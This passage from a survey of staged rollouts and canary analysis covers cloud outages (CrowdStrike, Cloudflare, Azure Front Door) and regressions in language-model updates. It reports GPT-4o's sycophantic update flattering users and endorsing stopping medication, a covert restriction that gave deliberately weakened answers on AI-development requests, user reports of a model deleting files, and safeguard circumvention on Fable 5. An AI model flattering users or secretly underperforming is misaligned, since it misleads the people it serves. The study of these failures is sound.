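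FBDetect takes longer than 13 minutes in practice because it compares the fleet before and after a change, and many other events also affect CPU use. For the smallest regressions on this platform, it compares four hours of data with the previous ten days and uses another six hours to check that the change persists. In one month, its filters reduced about four million apparent changes to 217 reports. Developers confirmed 49 of these as real regressions and rejected 21. They did not clearly judge the other 147, so precision could be between 23 and 90 percent.

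Recall is even less certain. The platform recorded four performance incidents in 2023, and FBDetect missed none that it was supposed to catch. It detected two, but developers did not act in time. In the third, a developer had not connected the relevant metric to FBDetect, and the fourth did not result from a code or configuration change. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that developers would probably not notice a tiny regression that FBDetect missed, so it would never be counted.

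Small regressions are much easier to detect on services with many servers. For a billing service with only 16 servers, the smallest detectable regression is 0.5 percent, 100 times larger than on the PHP platform. Testing before release does not fully solve the problem. Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* that Meta's test system can find regressions of 0.01 percent, but has too few machines to reproduce the scale and complexity of the live service.

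Pooling data from the whole fleet gives up the main protection of a canary, because every server may already be running the new version by the time the regression is visible. Meta can tolerate a few hours of slightly higher CPU use, but an operator could not accept a few hours of serious harm to users.

A change to shared code can also affect many services at once. Uber analyzed 500,000 changes to its shared code and found that 1.4 percent, or about 7,000, affected more than 100 services each. Many of these services can detect a fault and roll back automatically, but some may miss a fault that affects them.

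### Results at CloudKitchens in 2025

Dauginis and Chen report more recent results from a smaller operator, CloudKitchens. The company used to release new versions to three regions, one hour apart, so that engineers could stop a bad release after the first. Many bad releases still reached the third region unnoticed. The company then introduced automatic comparisons between a canary and a fresh control. The first version of this system prevented several dozen bugs a month in critical services from reaching full production.

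In the third quarter of 2025, the improved system blocked more than 1,100 bad releases, 82 percent more than in the previous quarter. The number of canary releases rose by 28 percent, so the share that the system blocked rose by about 42 percent. Dauginis and Chen attribute this rise to their improvements to the system, but more faulty code or more false alarms would have the same effect. To estimate how often the system is wrong, the company classifies some randomly chosen releases by hand and most others with a language model, but the article does not give the error rates.

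CloudKitchens describes two kinds of failure that the first version of its canary analysis missed. If a developer accidentally deleted a function, the canary produced no figures for it, so there was nothing to compare. In other cases, a release changed the format of shared data to one that old programs could not read. The canary then had fewer errors than the control, because only the canary could read the new format. CloudKitchens now also follows requests across all its most important services and measures how many succeed and how long they take.

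### Which failures the records cover

Few canary systems have a detailed public record. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on testing unreleased code against live services, cites Google's Canary Analysis Service, Kayenta, Gandalf and Meta's Conveyor. Most of the published figures come from engineers who built or ran the systems, and outsiders cannot check the underlying data.

The figures mainly concern whether software works, how fast it runs and how much CPU and memory it uses. Azure's record covers crashes, restarts and failed calls. Meta's covers CPU use, memory, response times and error rates, and CloudKitchens' covers failures and delays in processing orders. Google's service also evaluates new data sets, but one of its example checks compares only their size in memory and doesn't test whether the data are correct.

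Meta's tools also monitor machine-learning models, but Wang and colleagues report on the computing resources the models use. None of the operators reports how often a canary caught a model whose answers had become less accurate or more harmful. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* describes a similar limit in the research on canary releases, where researchers judge new versions by system metrics or by engagement (how much people use a product).

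## Outages in which staged rollout was missing, bypassed or passed

Several of the largest recent outages began with a faulty update that no canary stopped. The security company CrowdStrike and the network operator Cloudflare sent their updates to every machine at once. At Microsoft's Azure Front Door, engineers bypassed a protection that had worked, and 20 days later another faulty configuration passed every check. All these faults caused crashes or failed requests, which canaries usually catch.

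### CrowdStrike: an update without stages

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that looks for attacks on customers' computers. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions, which contain program code, and customers decide when to install them. It also sends out "Rapid Response Content", which contains only patterns for recognizing new attack techniques. In 2024, customers could not decide when this content was installed.

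CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage of 19 July 2024 to a mismatch in a sensor version released that February. This version introduced a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. A pattern that used the 21st field could therefore make the sensor examine a value that did not exist.

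For almost five months, no pattern required CrowdStrike's sensor to read a value for the 21st field. The company's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard there, which matches anything. So did the first four patterns it released, in March and April, and they caused no trouble. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which specified a value for the 21st field. A checking program, the Content Validator, approved the file because it checked it against a definition with 21 fields. But the sensor's list held only 20 values, so when the sensor looked for the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list and Windows crashed.

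CrowdStrike released the patterns without a staged rollout because it trusted an earlier stress test, the validator and the previous successful releases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. But none of those releases had used the field that failed. The company also designed this type of content for speed, since attackers change their methods quickly. Yet CrowdStrike (2024) describes the update as part of "regular operations", meant to gather data on possible new techniques, so a short delay would probably have done little harm.

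A canary would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because a machine with the new file crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of activity the template covers. The Stack points out that CrowdStrike relied on the validator instead of testing such updates on real machines first.

CrowdStrike published the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The crashes affected machines that were online during those 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update hit about 8.5 million Windows machines. This was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of the affected machines first and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed.

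Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. The sensor's driver loads early in start-up to detect malicious programs that also start early, so a machine with the faulty file could crash again before it could download a corrected one. According to GeekWire, the remedy was to start the machine in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to do this by hand on each computer unless they found a way to automate it.

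According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 percent of the Windows sensors were online again by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July. A canary would have reduced the number of machines that needed repair, but not the work needed to repair each one. CrowdStrike now releases new patterns in stages, starting with a canary, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

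### Cloudflare and Google: staged software, unstaged data

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot, and the model needs a file listing the features to examine. In November 2025, a database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new types of bot.

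Cloudflare (2025) describes how this file caused the company's worst outage since 2019. On 18 November, engineers began changing access permissions in the database, and the query returned duplicate entries wherever they had made the change. The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file contained more than the 200 allowed by the software that read it. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many people. A check that counted only server errors could have missed the second fault.

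Cloudflare had introduced the database change gradually, but this did not limit the damage. Each file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, and every file went to the whole network. Traffic failed, recovered and failed again, which made engineers suspect an attack. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, within minutes of the first errors, but Cloudflare did not stop distributing new files until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06. If Cloudflare had released each file in stages, only the machines that had received a bad one would have failed, and engineers could have found the cause much sooner.

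Cloudflare already used staged rollouts with automatic rollback for its software. Its *Code Orange* (2025) explains that new program versions go first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. Configuration changes, however, reached the whole network within seconds.

The same gap caused another outage on 5 December. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers were gradually introducing a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so they turned it off through the global configuration system, which had no staged rollout. Turning it off triggered a bug that had existed for years, and requests failed for about 25 minutes for customers who accounted for 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

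Google had a similar outage on 12 June 2025. It had released new code region by region, according to its incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025), but the part that later failed never ran during the rollout because only a particular kind of policy change would activate it. When a change of that kind arrived with some fields left blank by mistake, Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds and the program crashed in every region. AWS's rule of waiting for a minimum number of calls addresses this problem, but only if a team applies it to the right function.

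### Azure Front Door, 9 October 2025: a protection bypassed

Azure Front Door forwards web requests to customers' applications from more than 200 locations. Unlike Cloudflare at the time, it already released customers' configuration changes in stages. In the process described in *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), a central system called the control plane translates each change into metadata that the servers can read. A protection system called ConfigShield then sends the metadata to a few test locations, then to canary locations and finally to the rest in growing waves. At every stage, errors and response times must stay within strict limits, and ConfigShield rechecks the earlier stages.

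Customers expect their changes to take effect quickly, so the whole process took only about 5 to 10 minutes. Microsoft takes two to three weeks to release a new version of the service's own software.

On 7 October, a customer's change triggered a defect in the control plane, which produced metadata that the servers could not process safely. ConfigShield blocked the metadata. Two days later, engineers tried to clear the stuck metadata by hand, which bypassed ConfigShield. The metadata spread beyond the canary locations and crashed servers. According to Microsoft, availability fell by about 6 percent in Europe and 16 percent in Africa.

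According to a published copy of Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)*, the cleanup began at 07:30 UTC and customers noticed the first effects at 07:50. At 09:04, engineers recognized the cause as a bug they had identified earlier. The failures peaked at 09:15. Availability recovered by 12:50, although some customers may have had slow responses for longer.

The canary process had therefore produced the correct result, but the cleanup operation was not required to follow it. Microsoft has since changed its tools so that cleanup and maintenance must pass through the same stages as any other change.

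Operators may need a way around their controls in an emergency, so they cannot remove every bypass. During Cloudflare's two outages, its own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed and delayed the repair. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company has since created backup access to 18 key services and practiced using it with more than 200 employees. Such access shortens an outage, but it also lets more people make changes that no canary has tested.

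### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025: every check passed

In the second outage at Azure Front Door, nobody bypassed the protection. The failure developed in six steps:

1. A sequence of configuration changes, handled by two different versions of the control plane, produced incompatible metadata.
2. The servers at the first stage loaded the metadata and used it to answer requests. Errors and response times stayed within their limits, so the servers reported success.
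3. ConfigShield moved on to the next stage, where the same thing happened, and so on until the metadata had reached every location.
4. Because the rollout had finished successfully, the system saved the new configuration as the last known good, the version it would use for an automatic rollback.
5. On each server, a master process then began to delete old configuration data that no request was using any more. It relied on a count of how many users each piece of data still had. A bug in this count crashed the master process.
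6. The master process controlled the processes that answered customers' requests, so its crash shut down the whole server.

The deletion ran asynchronously, so a server reported success without waiting for it to finish. ConfigShield therefore measured the servers' health before they carried out the step that crashed them. The crash was easy to detect, but by the time it happened the faulty configuration had been deployed everywhere.

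Overwriting the "last known good" version made the situation worse. The label meant only that a rollout had finished without a detected fault, and automatically returning to that version would have restored the same metadata. Microsoft has since made it possible to return to any earlier saved version with one click.

The outage lasted nearly eight and a half hours, from 15:41 UTC until 00:05 the next day, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a customer's status report. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* reports that Microsoft blocked further configuration changes at 17:30 and began deploying a last known good configuration at 17:40. At 18:45 its engineers began recovering servers by hand and gradually returning traffic to them.

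*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains why this took so long. After a crash of the master process, a server could normally recover in about an hour from a local copy of its translated configurations. On 29 October, a defect in the recovery process invalidated these copies, so the servers had to fetch and translate the configurations of hundreds of thousands of customers again, which took about four and a half hours. A rollback can therefore be slow even when engineers know which version they want.

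In a preliminary review quoted by InfoQ, Microsoft blamed a software defect that let the change bypass its safety checks. In the later account by Tiwari and colleagues, the checks ran and the configuration passed them. An operator can fix a bypass by closing the path around the checks, but if a faulty change passes them, the checks must measure something different or take their measurements later.

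### Delayed crashes and the length of a stage

A delayed crash can fall outside the observation window just as slow harm can. Suppose a rollout has stages of equal length b, and a fault crashes a server after a delay D from the time it receives the change. When the first canary server crashes, the rollout has reached stage

1 + ⌊D / b⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, unless it has already finished. The table compares two rollouts of five stages, one lasting 10 minutes in total and the other 45. The number of stages is invented, but the totals are close to those of Azure Front Door before and after the outages.

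| Delay before the crash | Stages of 2 minutes | Stages of 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | stage 1 | stage 1 |
| 7 minutes | stage 4 | stage 1 |
| 12 minutes | finished | stage 2 |
| 2 hours | finished | finished |

Longer stages help only with faults that appear before the rollout ends. Operators can also make faults appear sooner by having the system do the risky work before it reports success. Microsoft's servers now process each configuration synchronously, before the rollout continues, so any fault caused by incompatible metadata should show within 10 seconds. The company also added stages and lengthened the bake time, which raised the total rollout time to about 45 minutes. By March 2026, after the other safeguards were in place, it had reduced this to about 20 minutes.

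One of these safeguards is an extra process on each server, which Microsoft calls the Food Taster. It loads every new configuration first, in isolation, and handles no customer traffic. If it crashes, the rest of the server continues with the old configuration. In a January 2026 drill, engineers deliberately gave it a faulty configuration. Tiwari and colleagues report that the process crashed, the system stopped the update within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing.

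The drill tested a crash during processing, the kind of fault the Food Taster was built to catch. A process without customer traffic cannot reveal faults that only certain requests trigger, and Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that such faults can go undetected even in a rollout of several weeks. Microsoft therefore also changed the servers to keep answering requests if the master process crashes.

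A check can also end too early because it measures the wrong thing, as in another Azure outage on 30 September 2026. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an update to the gateways that connect customers' own networks to its cloud. Each gateway has redundant instances, and the system updates the second only when the first is healthy again. But it marked restarted instances as healthy before they had recovered their configuration and network routes. It then updated the second instance, and some customers lost their connection because neither instance had the routes needed to send traffic.

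The staging had also partly failed, because Microsoft had temporarily paused these updates and a large number resumed within a short time when the pause expired. This overloaded the service that supplies the gateways' configurations. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways loaded the last known good configurations stored on the machines and reconnected. The stored versions worked because the problem was in the restart and the overloaded service, not the configurations. Microsoft plans to introduce stricter health checks for these gateways by March 2027.

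### What outage reports leave out

Companies publish reports on large failures because customers notice them and demand an explanation. They rarely publish anything when a canary stops a bad release. ConfigShield's success on 7 October 2025, for example, became public only because engineers bypassed it two days later and caused an outage.

Because of this selection, such reports can't be used to estimate how often staged rollouts fail. Suppose one company produces 200 bad releases in a year and its canaries stop 198 of them, while another produces two and its canaries stop neither. Both will publish two outage reports, although canaries caught 99 percent of the first company's bad releases and none of the second's.

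The total number of releases is usually missing as well. In a rare exception, Cloudflare reported that the deployment process for one of its systems ran more than 50 times in seven days. At that rate, the system would have about 2,600 deployments a year, and almost none would appear in an outage report.

Operators' claims about prevention are also hard to test. Cloudflare says its new staged process would have detected the faulty file of November 2025 before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible, because the file caused errors as soon as the software loaded it. That reasoning does not apply to Azure's metadata of 29 October, which caused no errors until the rollout was over. To measure how often canaries succeed, researchers need records of every release, including those a canary stopped, as Li and colleagues had for Gandalf.

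## Language-model updates that passed testing and were later reversed

A faulty chatbot update can make answers worse without crashing a server, producing an error code or slowing the service. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have described three such cases in detail. Each time, the company's evaluations failed to reveal how serious the fault was, and user complaints helped expose it.

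### What an update can change

ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The company can change at least five parts of such a service:

- The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it responds. Changing them takes more training.
- The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. The company can rewrite it without any training.
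- Default settings control, for example, how much the model reasons before it answers.
- The surrounding software, often called the harness, passes the conversation to the model and carries out the actions it requests, such as editing a file.
- The serving code runs the model on specialized chips, picks each token from the probabilities that the model calculates, and assigns requests to servers.

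OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company produces new weights for ChatGPT. Engineers take a pretrained model and train it further on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one update.

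### GPT-4o, April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT when, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used the service each week. The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in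 check.

Before the release, the new version had gone through four kinds of checks:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered subjects such as mathematics and programming as well as the model's personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users. They also covered questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used its tests for false statements and deception more to track progress than to block a release.
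- Expert testers talked to the model at length, a step that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.
- In a small A/B test, some users received the new version, and they seemed to like it.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release checks measured sycophancy, and testers had not been explicitly told to look for it. The company had to choose between favorable numbers and the impressions of a few experts, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

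The A/B test was a weak safeguard against this fault. It measured users' ratings, their preferences between answers and their usage, and training had just rewarded the model for good ratings. A model that has learned to win users' approval tends to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, completed it on Friday and monitored the results over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday, 28 April, they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the old version back but paying users did not yet, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll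 Back Update* (2025).

OpenAI therefore spent the two days monitoring an update that everyone had already received. A staged schedule like AWS's would have exposed fewer people to the sycophantic version if complaints from a smaller group had been enough to stop the rollout. That is uncertain, because the A/B test had suggested that users liked the update.

The programmer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, to a good outage postmortem in a commentary of the same title. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was following automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts' judgment.

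OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only impressions or indirect measurements and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and planned a voluntary "alpha" test for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle changes from then on, along with their known limitations.

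### Claude, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three bugs in the serving code that overlapped in time. Anthropic runs several Claude models, including Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, on three kinds of chips, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so any change to the serving code has to work on all three.

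The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in load balancing, the distribution of requests among servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

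During this period, about 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too. Misrouting was far less common for customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google. On Amazon's service, it peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

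The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious error. According to an Anthropic status notice quoted by Willison, the bug affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Sonnet 4 remained affected until 2 September.

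The third bug affected the choice of the next token. The serving code calculates a probability for each possible token, discards the least likely ones and draws at random from the rest. On the TPUs, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers. As a result, the steps could rank different tokens as the most likely, and the code sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it on 26 August 2025, when it deployed code that corrected the mismatch.

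But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. The code used a fast approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behavior changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

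Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems with Opus 3 that seemed to come from the same bug. It also rolled the change back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the bug there. It deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all customers of Amazon's service until 18 September.

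### Why canary groups and benchmarks did not reveal the bugs

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also test it by hand and deploy it to small canary groups first. Anthropic's report does not include how large these groups are or how long the trials last, but it gives several reasons why the checks failed.

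One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as one wrong token in the middle of a solution, and the benchmark then counts the answer as correct. The scores also varied too much by chance to reveal a small decline.

The small share of affected requests made the problem harder to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of normal answers and 10 percent of misrouted answers are bad. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall share of bad answers rises from 5 to 5.04 percent. By the sample-size formula for failed requests, a canary and a control would each need about 4.8 million judged answers to detect the increase. If 16 percent are misrouted, the share rises to 5.8 percent, and about 13,000 answers per group are enough. Comparing misrouted requests directly with correctly routed ones would need only about 440 per group, but engineers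 would first have to suspect the routing.

The largest increase also came from a change that seemed unrelated to answer quality, the load-balancing change of 29 August. No canary test of the 5 August change could have shown what this later change would do. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further because they limit Anthropic engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported as feedback. Some failures of this kind might still be easy to detect automatically, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken serving code, and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, which could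 catch a routing error that develops after a release has finished.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Half a year later, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three further changes. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the serving code worked properly this time, and developers who called the models directly through the company's API had no problems.

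On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. After many of them complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, the company restored the higher setting on 7 April.

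On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented the service from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

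Human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and daily use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch this bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. They later gave the faulty code to Anthropic's automated reviewer, which found the bug when it used the newer Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6.

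On 16 April, with the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

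### How three changes looked like noise

The changes affected different users at different times. Someone who used the default settings and often returned to old sessions had one problem from 4 March, two from 26 March, one from 7 April, none from 10 April and a new one from 16 April. Someone who always chose high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Users' combined complaints therefore had no common symptom or clear starting date.

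Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. The company restored the higher effort on 7 April, but the caching bug continued for another three days, so some users would have seen little improvement.

Gandalf can separate the effects of overlapping updates at Azure because it has records of when each machine received each one. A complaint that "Claude has become worse" does not show which changes the user had received or when. Anthropic could have separated the effects of its changes by giving each one to a random share of users and comparing them with the rest, but it would also have needed a measure of quality sensitive enough to detect the difference.

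Some users collected their own evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions. She found that Claude increasingly edited code without studying it first. Her audit compares different periods, so other changes during those weeks may have contributed to the change. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms closely match the three causes.

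A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with Claude Code notices a drop in quality and can correct course. In an automated process, the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later, so complaint counts will underrepresent automated uses.

Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every system prompt change. It also promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less intelligent. It had evidently not used these safeguards consistently before, so this case is weaker evidence about the limits of staged rollouts than the two earlier ones.

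### The cases compared

The table gives the time from the start of each release to the first rollback or fix, unless it states otherwise.

| Change | What changed | Checks before release | How the fault came to light | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | weights | offline and safety evaluations, expert testing, small A/B test | monitoring and complaints after full release | 4 days, plus about 1 day for the rollback |
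| Claude: misrouted requests | serving code | Anthropic's usual benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups | investigation prompted by complaints | 30 days; 44 days for all customers |
| Claude: corrupted output | serving code | the same | the same investigation | 8 days |
| Claude: token selection | serving code | the same | the same investigation, then reports about Opus 3 | 9 days; 17 days for Opus 3 |
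| Claude Code: lower effort | default setting | internal evaluations | complaints | 34 days |
| Claude Code: caching bug | surrounding software | code reviews, automated tests, use by staff | complaints | 15 days |
| Claude Code: length limit | system prompt | several weeks of internal evaluations | broader evaluation during the investigation | 4 days |

Only the length limit was found by an evaluation, which engineers ran because they were already looking for a fault. The companies do not mention an automatic rollback in any of the seven cases.

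### Faults in the model and faults around it

The GPT-4o update changed the tendencies that training had built into the model's weights. The other changes did not alter the weights. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, therefore concluded that the models themselves did not cause the problems of March and April 2026.

This difference affects how a company can test for a fault. Correct serving code should produce nearly the same probabilities from the same weights on every chip, so engineers can compare a suspect system with one that works. Two of the three bugs of 2025 did not affect customers of Amazon's and Google's services, who formed an accidental control group. In 2026, direct access to the models worked normally, which suggested that the fault was in the software around them.

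The old version of GPT-4o was better than the new, sycophantic one, but comparing the two was not enough to show this. An update is meant to change the model, so someone has to decide which changes are harmful. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it.

The lower effort setting and the length limit do not fit neatly into either group. Both worked as Anthropic intended but reduced quality more than its first tests had shown. A system prompt can also change behavior considerably without new weights, which is why OpenAI could use one to reduce GPT-4o's flattery within hours.

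Even a long investigation can miss a software fault. After complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the Codex team's report *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) described no single large cause, only shifts in behavior and several smaller problems. The programmer Fitch writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that one fault remained. A security measure released on 1 October 2025 had changed the settings that Codex passed to other programs it started, and some of those programs then silently fell back to another way of working. The fault appeared only in public builds and on computers with certain settings. Fitch says he reported the cause on 8 January 2026 and that it was fixed the next day, 100 days after the security measure's release. This is his own account, and it does not show how much of the reported decline the fault explains.

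### Later cases in 2026

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch on 9 June 2026 because of a government order, not because the release had failed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

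According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around the model's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. A new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of attempts, but it also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. We therefore can't infer from the suspension whether a canary would have caught a regression.

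Because of criticism, Anthropic reversed its decision to hide a restriction on Fable 5. At launch, the company had deliberately set the model to give weakened answers to requests about developing advanced AI systems, without telling the user. It estimated that this affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics learned of the restriction from a paragraph in the 319-page document that accompanied the model. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the restriction visible, but it did not remove it.

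In July 2026, soon after launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI adjusted default settings because users were reaching their limits too quickly. It also acknowledged that some existing processes involving several AI agents had become worse, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. Some users said the model had deleted their files or databases, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* cautions that no statistically reliable evidence showed the model was at fault. Neither article reports a rollback.

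OpenAI also released an update whose drawbacks it had already measured. On 29 October 2026 it changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than the August model. In the company's test on health questions, answers became about 12 percent shorter and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions.

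The score on a mental-health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's score was equally uncertain and the two errors were independent, the drop is

3.05 / (√2 × 0.97) = 2.2

standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2.6 percent of the time, so the drop would narrowly miss the 2 percent limit that Kayenta uses. OpenAI published these declines but, as the website Mixed pointed out, no comparative results on flattery, the behavior that the update was meant to improve.

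## Measuring how behavior changes from one model version to the next

A tester can determine whether a model's answers have changed by comparing samples of text from the two versions, without knowing what a good answer is. Determining whether the answers have become worse requires a standard for good answers, a way to apply it, and enough graded answers to distinguish a real decline from chance.

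### Comparing two samples of text

Language models usually draw tokens at random, so even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. A tester therefore has to collect many answers from each version. The tester can then use a two-sample test to measure the distance between the two sets and check whether chance could explain it.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single prompt, it is

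MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)].

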